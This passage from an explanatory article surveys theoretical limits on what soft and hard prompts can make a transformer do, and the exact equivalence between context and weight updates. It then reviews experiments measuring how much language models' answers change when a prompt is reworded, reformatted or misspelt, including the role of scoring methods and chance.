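where λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1. The MLP gives the required answers only if these two vectors equal certain targets, **t**₁ and **t**₂. Wang and colleagues choose the examples so that **c**₁ and **c**₂ are perpendicular to each other and to both targets. To reach **t**₁, the prompt has to cancel **c**₁, so **p** needs a negative component in that direction. To reach **t**₂, **p** must have no component in that direction at all, because neither **c**₂ nor **t**₂ has one. No vector can do both, and a longer prompt only supplies another **p**.

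Changing the weights solves the problem, because the two examples reach the MLP as different vectors and a retrained MLP can map each to its own answer. Wang and colleagues tested both soft prompts and weight changes on three such datasets with ten-dimensional tokens. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding soft tokens stopped reducing the error. Fine-tuning the MLP brought the error almost to zero, and LoRA with matrices of width 2 brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

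They also compared how many trainable numbers each method needs in a single layer. For some sets of *n* examples, a soft prompt needs at least *n* tokens of *d* numbers each, while a multiple of *nd* numbers is enough for LoRA. These totals are of the same order, so the comparison doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer. The two-example dataset is stronger evidence for changing weights, because no number of prompt tokens is enough for it.

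The proof requires that the MLP turn at most a few different inputs into the same output, and that the attention matrices have full rank, which they usually don't in real models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these assumptions and allows several heads and approximate answers, but the transformer still has only one layer. Wang and colleagues have a theorem for deeper networks, but it applies only if the weights and the prompt are small enough that no two inputs produce exactly the same output. Large models have dozens of layers, and nobody has shown that a comparable pair of examples exists for them. Any limit on soft prompts also applies to hard prompts, because the embeddings of ordinary tokens are one possible choice of soft-prompt vectors.

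### How much a prompt can carry

Another limit follows from counting alone and needs no assumptions about layers or attention. Take a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It has 100,000ⁿ possible prompts of length *n*. Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes it answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, asked one at a time, according to an arbitrary answer key. There are 2^10,000 possible keys, and each prompt produces only one of them. If some prompt is to exist for every key, then

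100,000ⁿ ≥ 2^10,000,  so  *n* ≥ 10,000 × log 2 / log 100,000 ≈ 602.06

With 602 tokens or fewer, there are more answer keys than prompts, so some keys are unreachable no matter how good the model is. Even if a tenth of the answers may be wrong, the minimum prompt length is still about 320 tokens.

By the same count, a weight-level intervention can hold far more information than a typical prompt. The two thin LoRA matrices described earlier contain 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits per number. A prompt would need about 63,000 tokens to hold as much. These figures are upper limits, and neither method necessarily comes close to them. Most rules that people want are also much shorter than an arbitrary answer key. "Answer yes if the number is even" determines all 10,000 answers in a handful of tokens, provided the model can already identify even numbers.

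Soft prompts are harder to count because their entries can take infinitely many values. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that, when a transformer's inputs are bounded, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Two soft prompts that are close enough together therefore have practically the same effect, and only finitely many prompts differ in any way that matters. As a result, the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can reliably teach grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, for any weights and any number of layers.

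Meyer and colleagues also prove that a prompt of any length can carry only a limited amount of new information, and they describe this as the first formal proof of why models do worse with long contexts. When the tolerated error is small, however, their formula puts the limit at roughly (2*Lr*)ᵈ pairs, where *r* is the size of the largest token vector and *d* is the number of entries in it. With *Lr* = 5 and *d* = 768, this is 10⁷⁶⁸. No prompt could hold that many pairs, so if models get worse after a few hundred thousand tokens, there must be another reason.

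In a later paper, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, the same group gives a bound that real models do approach (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026). They count the texts that a model can produce under greedy decoding. Any transformer with finite precision can produce only finitely many, whatever the prompt. Prompts can make it produce arbitrary text up to a certain length, which grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond a threshold, the share of texts it can produce falls exponentially. On models of various designs and sizes, the predicted limit was within a factor of ten of the measured one. This limit may explain why transformers copy a text almost perfectly up to a certain length and then suddenly fail.

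### Hard prompts

Most of this theory concerns soft prompts, which users of closed models usually can't supply. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary tokens in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. In their set-up, a task is a finite set of questions with required answers, and the same prompt goes before every question. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and a prompt solves the task if the average loss is below a chosen threshold. The model's weights are fixed and its attention uses softmax. Most of their results concern polynomial-length prompts, which have at most *c*ℓᵈ tokens, where ℓ is the length of the longest answer and *c* and *d* are constants.

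Deciding whether a suitable polynomial-length prompt exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the model with the prompt and calculating the loss. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves every instance quickly. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together. The result holds even for tasks with a single question, and it implies that finding the best prompt is at least as hard.

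This result covers the worst case over all possible transformers and tasks. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers still train networks because good enough weights suffice. The theorem means that no practical search method can guarantee the best prompt for every model, unless all NP problems can be solved quickly. It does not establish how hard it is to find a good prompt for one particular model.

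Some tasks have no suitable prompt. If the answers have a maximum length, a designer who knows the questions can build a transformer that a suitable prompt will steer to almost any set of answers. Without a maximum length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can be steered this way with polynomial-length prompts. The proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, until the model cannot achieve a low loss on both.

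For any given transformer, a prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer. For example, the prompt might grow from 100 to 200 tokens while the answer grows from 10,000 to 40,000. Such a prompt does little to lower the average loss on a long answer that was improbable without it.

A short prompt can still change everything the model writes. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token of a given answer when it already has the earlier ones. Once an answer contains 500 tokens of French, a model will probably continue in French with or without the instruction "Answer in French". The instruction therefore hardly affects the average loss, even though the answer might have started in English without it.

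A very long prompt can make a model give nearly the same response to different questions. This happens when two questions have the same number of tokens and end in the same token, such as a question mark, and the answer is longer than either question. If a long enough prompt makes the model give some answer to the first question, the model will give the same answer to the second with almost the same probability. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". With such a prompt, the average loss on *N* questions of equal length that all need different answers cannot fall much below ln *N*. For a hundred questions that is about 4.6, the same loss as from choosing one of the hundred answers at random.

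This happens because softmax spreads attention over every token, so the question's share shrinks as the prompt grows. How long the prompt must be to overwhelm the question depends on the model, and the theorem gives no number. In a model with attention scores between −10 and 10, one token of the question can get e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much weight as a token of the prompt, so even a million-token prompt need not overwhelm the question. Yu and colleagues conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts", in contrast to training, where more data and more weights keep improving the results. The theorem supports this only in the limit of extremely long prompts.

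Yu and colleagues prove that prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, but only for certain transformers and tasks. Their advice to keep prompts in proportion to answers is broader than what they proved. For example, a two-page refund policy may be a good prompt for an assistant that answers yes or no.

The last theorem concerns whether a prompt that works on a sample of questions will also work on new ones. Let *N* be the number of sample questions, *T* the size of the vocabulary and *P* the maximum prompt length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of questions that a prompt solves in the sample differs from its share in the whole population by at most

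(√(8*P* ln(*T* + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √*N*

The sample therefore has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. Yu and colleagues also prove that without enough examples, a prompt can fit the sample and fail elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there is a transformer and a task for which some prompt of 374 tokens fits a typical sample of 1,000 questions but solves at most a tenth of the whole population of questions. A sample that only slightly exceeds the prompt length is thus too small to rule out this failure. The guarantee, however, requires about 945,000 examples to estimate the accuracy of a 100-token prompt to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, which is far more than anyone would collect.

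The requirement is so high because the guarantee covers every possible prompt at once, including one that a computer found by trying millions of wordings on the sample. If a person writes a prompt before seeing the test questions, ordinary statistics apply, and about 185 random questions give the same precision. If the person then keeps adjusting the prompt until it passes those same questions, 185 are no longer enough, and the situation becomes closer to the one Yu and colleagues describe.

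### Context as a temporary change of weights

Prompting leaves the weights alone, but a prompt has the same effect on the next token as a small change to them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived the change exactly. Let **a** be the attention output at some token without the prompt, **a** + **δ** the output with it, and *W* the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Now leave out the prompt and add to *W* the matrix

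Δ*W* = (*W***δ**)**a**ᵀ / ‖**a**‖²

Then (*W* + Δ*W*)**a** = *W***a** + *W***δ** = *W*(**a** + **δ**), so the MLP receives exactly what it would have received with the prompt. Δ*W* has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and it is the smallest matrix that has this effect.

The weight change is correct only for the token from which it was calculated, as a small example shows. Let *W* be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let **a** = (1, 0) and **δ** = (0, 3). Then Δ*W* has one non-zero entry, a 3 in the second row and first column, and the changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), as required. But if the attention output at another token is (0, 1), the changed matrix leaves it as it is, even though the prompt might well have altered it.

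Dherin and colleagues checked the whole-network version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers more positions in the text and in the network. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to the designs of current open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama, which also requires changing some scaling factors or output weights. In one test, the researchers prompted Gemma 3 for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They gave a second copy of the model no prompt, but recalculated its weights before every token to absorb the request and the words so far. At full precision the two copies produced identical tokens. At the lower precision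 common in practice they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them after a numerical correction.

Dherin and colleagues call these patches implicit because the hardware never computes them, and in normal use they never enter the model's weights. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't by itself explain why trained models follow instructions. It also doesn't imply that prompting can do whatever fine-tuning can. It gives a weight change for every prompt at each token, but the two-example dataset shows that many weight changes have no corresponding prompt.

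The formula has practical uses for people with access to the model's weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* combines the patches for many tokens into one lasting "thought patch" that replaces an instruction. The result is approximate because no single matrix satisfies every token's equation. In a small experiment by Dherin and colleagues, a patch fitted to more sample queries worked better on new ones. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, In-Context Compilation, which edits the weights directly to reproduce the shift in activations that a context causes.

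### How both sets of results can be true

"Prompts can do anything" is ambiguous in scope, like "Every manager signed a report". Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a transformer with a prompt for each computable function. It doesn't follow that every transformer has such prompts, and Wang and colleagues' dataset shows that a whole class of small transformers does not.

The counting limit applies even to Γ. Γ can carry out any program, but the prompt has to supply it, and Turing completeness does not limit how long that prompt may need to be. A prompt that imposes an arbitrary answer key on 10,000 questions, for example, has to contain the key in some form.

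Yu and colleagues' theorem about unreachable tasks is harder to reconcile with Turing completeness, because it applies to purpose-built transformers too. They reply that Γ is a special construction. The more important difference is probably that Γ uses hardmax attention, which can pick out one token from a text of any length, so a long program does not weaken its attention to the question. Softmax leaves some weight on every token. Γ also writes out its working before it answers, while Yu and colleagues score the answer directly.

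What a prompt can make a trained model do also depends on the training data. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats such a model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with the range of tasks in its training data and uses the prompt to narrow them down. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt with 20 heads in 100 tosses will make it predict about 20% heads. But no sequence of tosses will make it predict as if the coin must have a bias of either 20% or 80% heads, with nothing in between, because tosses always favour a single range of biases. Getting that behaviour with ordinary tokens would require changing the weights. Soft prompts can sometimes do more than ordinary tokens, because they can produce activations that no real token produces.

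Outsiders can't tell which of these limits matter for a commercial model. The constants in the theorems depend on the weights, which the developer keeps private, and a limit may apply only to prompts far longer than the context window. The existence proofs don't show how to find a prompt, or whether it would look like English. A product may also add search results, hidden instructions and tools that run code, which the theorems don't cover. Outsiders can still apply the counting bound, because it requires only the size of the vocabulary and a deterministic output. But it concerns arbitrary answer keys, and the shop's 30-day refund rule is far too simple to reach it. People have to test whether a given model still applies such a rule when someone rewords the prompt.

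## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

A shop could test its refund rule by writing it in two ways, "Refund customers who return an item within 30 days" and "Give a refund to customers who return an item within 30 days", and having a model apply each version to the same hundred returns. Researchers do this on a larger scale, taking questions with known answers, presenting each one in several forms that should mean the same, and comparing the results. Any difference must come from the wording, the scoring method or chance, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

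The mildest changes affect only the layout, such as capitals, spacing or the character between a label and its text. For example, "ANSWER - B" means the same as "Answer: B". Researchers also add typing errors, relabel or reorder the options in multiple-choice questions, and paraphrase whole sentences. Paraphrases need checking. When GPT-3.5 reworded the instructions for 25 tasks in *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), an annotator rejected one paraphrase in ten for one group of tasks and nearly one in six for another.

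### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, so they didn't have to check whether each variant kept the same meaning. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. A format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" consists of labels, a separator after each label and a divider between the fields. The grammar varies the capitals, separators and dividers but keeps the words of the labels, so the formats are equivalent by construction.

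Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the tool FormatSpread tests formats on small batches of questions. It uses half of its allotted tests to look for the best format, concentrating on those that seem most likely to be the best, and the other half to look for the worst in the same way. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

Sclar and colleagues tested how prompt format affects accuracy on 53 classification tasks, using Llama 2 and Falcon models and GPT-3.5. The largest spread between formats was 76 percentage points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. With ten formats per task, the median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The effect persisted in larger models, in models trained on instructions, and when prompts included more worked examples.

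People usually quote the 76-point spread, but the median spread is a better guide to an ordinary task. Some of that median spread could arise by chance, without any format being better than another. If each change of format only reshuffled at random which of 1,000 questions a model got right, the best and worst of ten formats could still differ by about five points. A spread of 76 points is far larger than that.

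The prompt's format also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found the same. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under an equivalent one. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which word to use with the other.

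In both studies, the researchers varied an instruction or format that applied to a whole set of questions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead tested rewordings of individual requests of the kind that users send to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, people corrected them, and an LLM judge estimated how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4's answer. Across the original and ten paraphrases, Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.9% with the best wording of each request, 9.4% with the worst, and 29.2% on average.

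Part of this gap comes from the method, because Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request. If wording had no systematic effect and each answer had a 30% chance of winning, at least one of the eleven answers would win for 98% of requests and at least one would lose for practically all of them, a gap of 98 points. The 45 points therefore indicate how much a model's answers to one request can vary, not how much a user could gain by learning to write better prompts. A user would also have trouble finding the best wording in advance. Even the three Llama models shared the same worst wording on only 2% of requests.

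A later experiment changed only one character. Prompts often contain a few worked examples before the actual question, with a separator between the examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator. They tested the models on MMLU, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) covering subjects from history to mathematics. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for a small Llama 3.1 model, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 and 29.4 for Gemma 2. The researchers could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. A Llama model almost nine times as large was no less sensitive to the choice of separator.

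OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest range in accuracy, from 78.6% with "@" as the separator to 33.0% with "?". But its average across all separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance (the standard deviation squared), and most of the other characters made much less difference. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen's accuracy by 14.2 points.

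### How much comes from the scoring

Many early experiments used log-likelihood scoring instead of scoring the text a model would have written. In this method, software compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. This can misjudge the model's answer when the prompt leads it towards a full sentence. If the model would have begun with "The correct answer is", all four letters are improbable as the first token, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer it would have gone on to give. Other experiments scored the written output but accepted only exact matches with the expected text, so "Paris, France" could fail where "Paris" passed.

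Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that such scoring had produced much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the request for an answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

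Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues compared them with a correlation coefficient that equals 1 when two templates put the models in the same order. For the four open-weight models, the average coefficient rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Changing the template could therefore still reorder the models, even with a judge that assessed the answers by meaning.

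Hua and colleagues checked the judge by repeating the ARC-Challenge test with a judge from another company, which gave almost the same figures. Human annotators also mostly agreed with the original judge. Some tasks don't need a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, software that recognised equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, gave results about as steady as the judge's.

This criticism applies to the largest gaps in the early work, because Sclar and colleagues mostly relied on the probabilities of permitted answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on two of their three benchmarks. It doesn't explain the 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat, because Cao and colleagues used an LLM judge. It may or may not explain the results of the separator experiment, since Hua and colleagues did not vary the character between worked examples.

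Strict scoring is also sometimes the right choice. If a company's software reads the model's output and expects a single letter, "The correct answer is B" will cause an error, even though a person reading it in a chat window would accept it. When rewording the prompt changes only the form of the answer, that is still a failure for the company.

### Typing errors, paraphrases and personas

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a wider range of changes. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how each model's accuracy differed from its accuracy on the originals. The changes fell into four groups: errors and spacing within the text, characters added around it, extra material such as a persona, and paraphrases. The worst drop in each group averaged 2.6 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

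The averages hide large differences between the changes. The table shows the accuracy, in percentage points, that four models lost from each change when the prompt contained no worked examples. A minus sign means a gain.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Random runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
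| Quotation marks around the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Worst of three paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| A persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| An emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Typing errors reduced Claude's performance about ten times as much as the worst paraphrase did, but they reduced GPT-5's less than twice as much. The software gave every word a 50% chance of being misspelt. Few users type that badly, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary carelessness. The results may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and its tidy prose could be easier for a model to follow than the original wording.

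Romanou and colleagues define two versions of a question as equivalent if the right answer stays the same and nothing needed to find it is lost. An LLM judge checked 2,400 altered questions and found only five that failed this test, for example because the software had broken up the phrase "greater than". The definition works less well for code. When the researchers split words in a set of programming tasks, the models copied the damage into their programs and wrote lines like this:

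```
return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)
```

A reader would overlook a stray space in an English question, but the same space inside a variable name makes a program fail even though its logic is right. Near-total failure on these coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about how models handle equivalent instructions.

The comparison between commercial models also has limits. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its accuracy on the unaltered questions was 74.0%, below Qwen's 81.5%. GPT-5 may show smaller drops when allowed to reason for longer. In a separate test with typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, however, writing out its reasoning reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The software also accepted an answer only if the model put a letter inside a special tag, so the format-related errors that Hua and colleagues describe may have contributed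 to some of the drops.

Advice on prompting often includes telling a model to play an expert or stressing how important a task is. In these tests, neither a persona nor an emotional phrase raised the average accuracy of any of the eight main models when the prompt contained no worked examples. With worked examples, the persona raised Qwen 32B's accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered the small Llama model's accuracy by 17 points. A developer would therefore have to test a persona on the particular model and prompt.

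Polite wording can also change a model's output. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Salinas and Morstatter on 11 classification tasks, in which adding polite expressions, or even spaces, changed models' predictions. The changed predictions may be better or worse, so this result doesn't settle whether saying "please" helps.

### Steady averages and unstable answers

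An accuracy figure can stay the same while the answers behind it change. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues look at each question under each wording. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of *Y* is the sum of two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var_questions(mean of *Y* over wordings) + mean over questions of Var_wordings(*Y*)

The first term is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second term is large when its answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. The model's brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

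In a small example, a model answers two questions under four wordings each. It answers question 1 correctly under all four and question 2 under two. Six of the eight answers are right, so the mean is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions have means of 1 and 0.5, and the variance of these means is 0.0625. Wording causes no variance on question 1 and a variance of 0.25 on question 2, or 0.125 on average. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

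On the six benchmarks, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares depend on which questions a test contains. If the example also included two questions that the model always got wrong, the share would fall from 67% to 27%, even though the model would be just as sensitive to wording. A high share can therefore mean that a model is sensitive to wording, or that few questions on the test are consistently easy or hard for it.

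A third question shows how this fits with the steady accuracy that Hua and colleagues found:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Question 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Question 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

The model gets two out of three questions right under every wording, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of zero. By that measure, it isn't sensitive to wording. Yet wording accounts for 75% of the variance in its answers, and its answers to two of the three questions are right under some wordings and wrong under others.

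Hua and colleagues' own data contain this pattern. For each of the six benchmarks, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on a set of short factual questions, 68% on mathematics and 52% on GPQA. These percentages include questions the model got wrong all 12 times, so they don't measure how often it was consistently right.

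On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 kept the same verdict on 86% of the questions. If it had answered the other 14% right or wrong at random, its accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That is close to the half point that Hua and colleagues measured with the LLM judge. Averages can be this steady simply because the changes cancel out over many questions.

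Large models' individual answers also vary more across prompts than their average accuracy suggests. *SCORE* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with ten prompts. Accuracy stayed between 69.5% and 73.9%, but the consistency rate, which measures how much the answers to each question agree across prompts, was 79.8%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had accuracy between 33.3% and 48.6% and a consistency rate of 47.9%.

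Hua and colleagues therefore have good evidence that researchers who score answers sensibly can rank models more reliably than earlier studies suggested. That is enough for someone choosing a model by its average accuracy. It is much less help to a customer whose refund depends on a single answer, because the shop might refund the right number of people under both versions of its rule but refund different people under each.

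### Opinions, medicine and other languages

Models' answers depend more on wording when a question has no right answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four families of open-weight models three factual tests and three surveys of political and social values, using several versions of the prompt for each question. On average, a model gave its most common answer in 84.9% of the versions for factual questions and 78.7% for survey questions.

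Changing the words had little effect. Average consistency was 0.913 after paraphrasing and 0.936 after replacing words with near-synonyms. Reordering the options lowered it to 0.407, with 0.485 on the factual tests and 0.328 on the surveys. The minimum for a question with four options is 0.25, which a model would score if it always picked the first option and each option came first equally often. Consistency on the surveys was close to this minimum, so the answers are poor evidence that a model holds any particular political view. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each survey question with the options in several orders.

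Two doctors may describe the same patient in different words, and a model should give both the same advice. Alkaeed gives examples of equivalent phrasings, such as "5 mg of amlodipine daily" and "five mg of amlodipine daily". In one illustration, a model correctly diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker, but answers pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) after a change in sentence structure.

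The study is weak evidence about current medical use because it tested old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and used software to choose the replacement terms. "Fever" and "pyrexia" are true synonyms, but the software also replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A model that changes its answer after such a substitution may be reacting to the change in meaning. Earlier work that Alkaeed cites found that GPT-4 was less sensitive. The model lost about 2.8% of its accuracy when researchers reordered the answer options, and spelling errors hardly affected it on a set of clinical questions.

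Much larger effects can occur in languages other than English. *AfriSyCo* (2026) examines how far assertive phrasing sways models when a prompt includes African-language content. The effect had the same direction in all three versions of the test, but its size ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 percentage points. When the researchers paraphrased a prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana, the model Qwen3-8B chose the target answer on two of 48 items, down from 34. This is an extreme case, from one small model and 48 items, but a single prompt would have given a badly misleading estimate of how easily the model is swayed.

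Instructions that get good results may also be less sensitive to rewording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 instructions, had software write ten variants of each, and used an LLM judge to score one model's answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had smaller standard deviations, and the relationship explained 70% of the variation in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the limits of the scoring scale probably explain part of it. If an instruction's answers average 95, none can score much higher and only a few can score very low. Some variants also added irrelevant background or vague qualifications, which slightly changed their meaning.

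Xie and colleagues recommend technical terms and explicit directions, such as replacing "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". An automatic rewriter based on this advice reduced the variance in coding tasks by 40.7%. But the replacement is less ambiguous than the original, because "inputs" could mean several things. The improvement may therefore come from telling the model more precisely what to do rather than from making it less sensitive to equivalent wordings.

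### Telling wording from chance

Romanou and colleagues ran each question only once under each wording, so they treat their brittleness scores as upper limits. In the example with two questions, the model answered question 2 correctly under two of four wordings. If it had answered ten times under each wording and been right about half the time under all four, the changes would have been due to chance. With only one run per wording, researchers cannot distinguish that case from one where the model always fails under two particular wordings.

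Many researchers set the temperature to zero, as Romanou and colleagues did for Claude and Kamal and colleagues did for all their models, but traffic on a shared server can still change the answers. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation among engineers for the remaining variation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Its engineers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results. A server also produces the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests.

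A researcher who tests one wording when traffic is light and another when it is heavy could therefore mistake an effect of traffic for an effect of wording. Alternating between the wordings spreads any traffic effect over both, and repeating each one shows how much the results vary by chance.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, used such repetitions with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to list the 20 most important genes from a table of gene measurements. Each of two wordings produced nearly identical lists over ten runs, so chance had little effect. To compare the wordings, Riasat divided the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 of 20 genes in common), 0.08 for Gemini (3 genes) and 1.00 for Claude (all 20).

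A user who ran only one of the prompts ten times would have seen no reason to doubt Gemini's list. However, the two prompts were not fully equivalent. Riasat acknowledges that one emphasized statistical significance more and the other emphasized the size of the effect, and a gene can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Gemini may have responded to a real difference in the instructions that the other models ignored. Claude's consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since in another test from the same series it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

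All three models came out in late 2025, and Romanou and colleagues' larger experiment did not include newer ones. A wording that works for one model often fails on another, even within the same family, so these figures may not hold for models released in 2026.

Closed models are also harder to test because outsiders don't know what happens to a prompt after they send it. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because of reports that the company's interface added hidden text to prompts or passed them to different models. Su and colleagues concentrated on open-weight models for a similar reason. If the provider changes the hidden text or the model between two tests, the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the researcher's change in wording. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can check that only the wording changed.

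## Why wording matters inside the model, and whether training can fix it

People who run an open-weight model themselves can also record its activations while it processes two versions of a prompt. Several groups have done this to find out how a change in wording affects the answer, and others have tried to remove the effect through training.

### From a changed prompt to a changed probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function. Its input is a hidden state **h**, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at some layer. Its output is log π(*y* | **h**), the logarithm of the probability of a particular next token *y*, usually the correct answer. Two wordings produce two hidden states, **h**₀ and **h**₁, and Δ**h** is the difference between them. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a known point from its slope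 at that point. Its first term gives

Δ log π ≈ **g** · Δ**h**

where **g** is the gradient of the output at **h**₀. Such a product can never be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the estimated change is at most ‖**g**‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖. Rewording should therefore have little effect if the two hidden states are close together or the output barely depends on them.

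Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, so the answers can differ.

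However, a high upper limit doesn't mean that the output changes much. If **g** = (3, 0) and Δ**h** = (0, 4), the limit is 12 but the estimated change is zero. The estimate is also reliable only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair either, because the classifier's vectors were all scaled to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and the language model's vectors may simply get longer from layer to layer.

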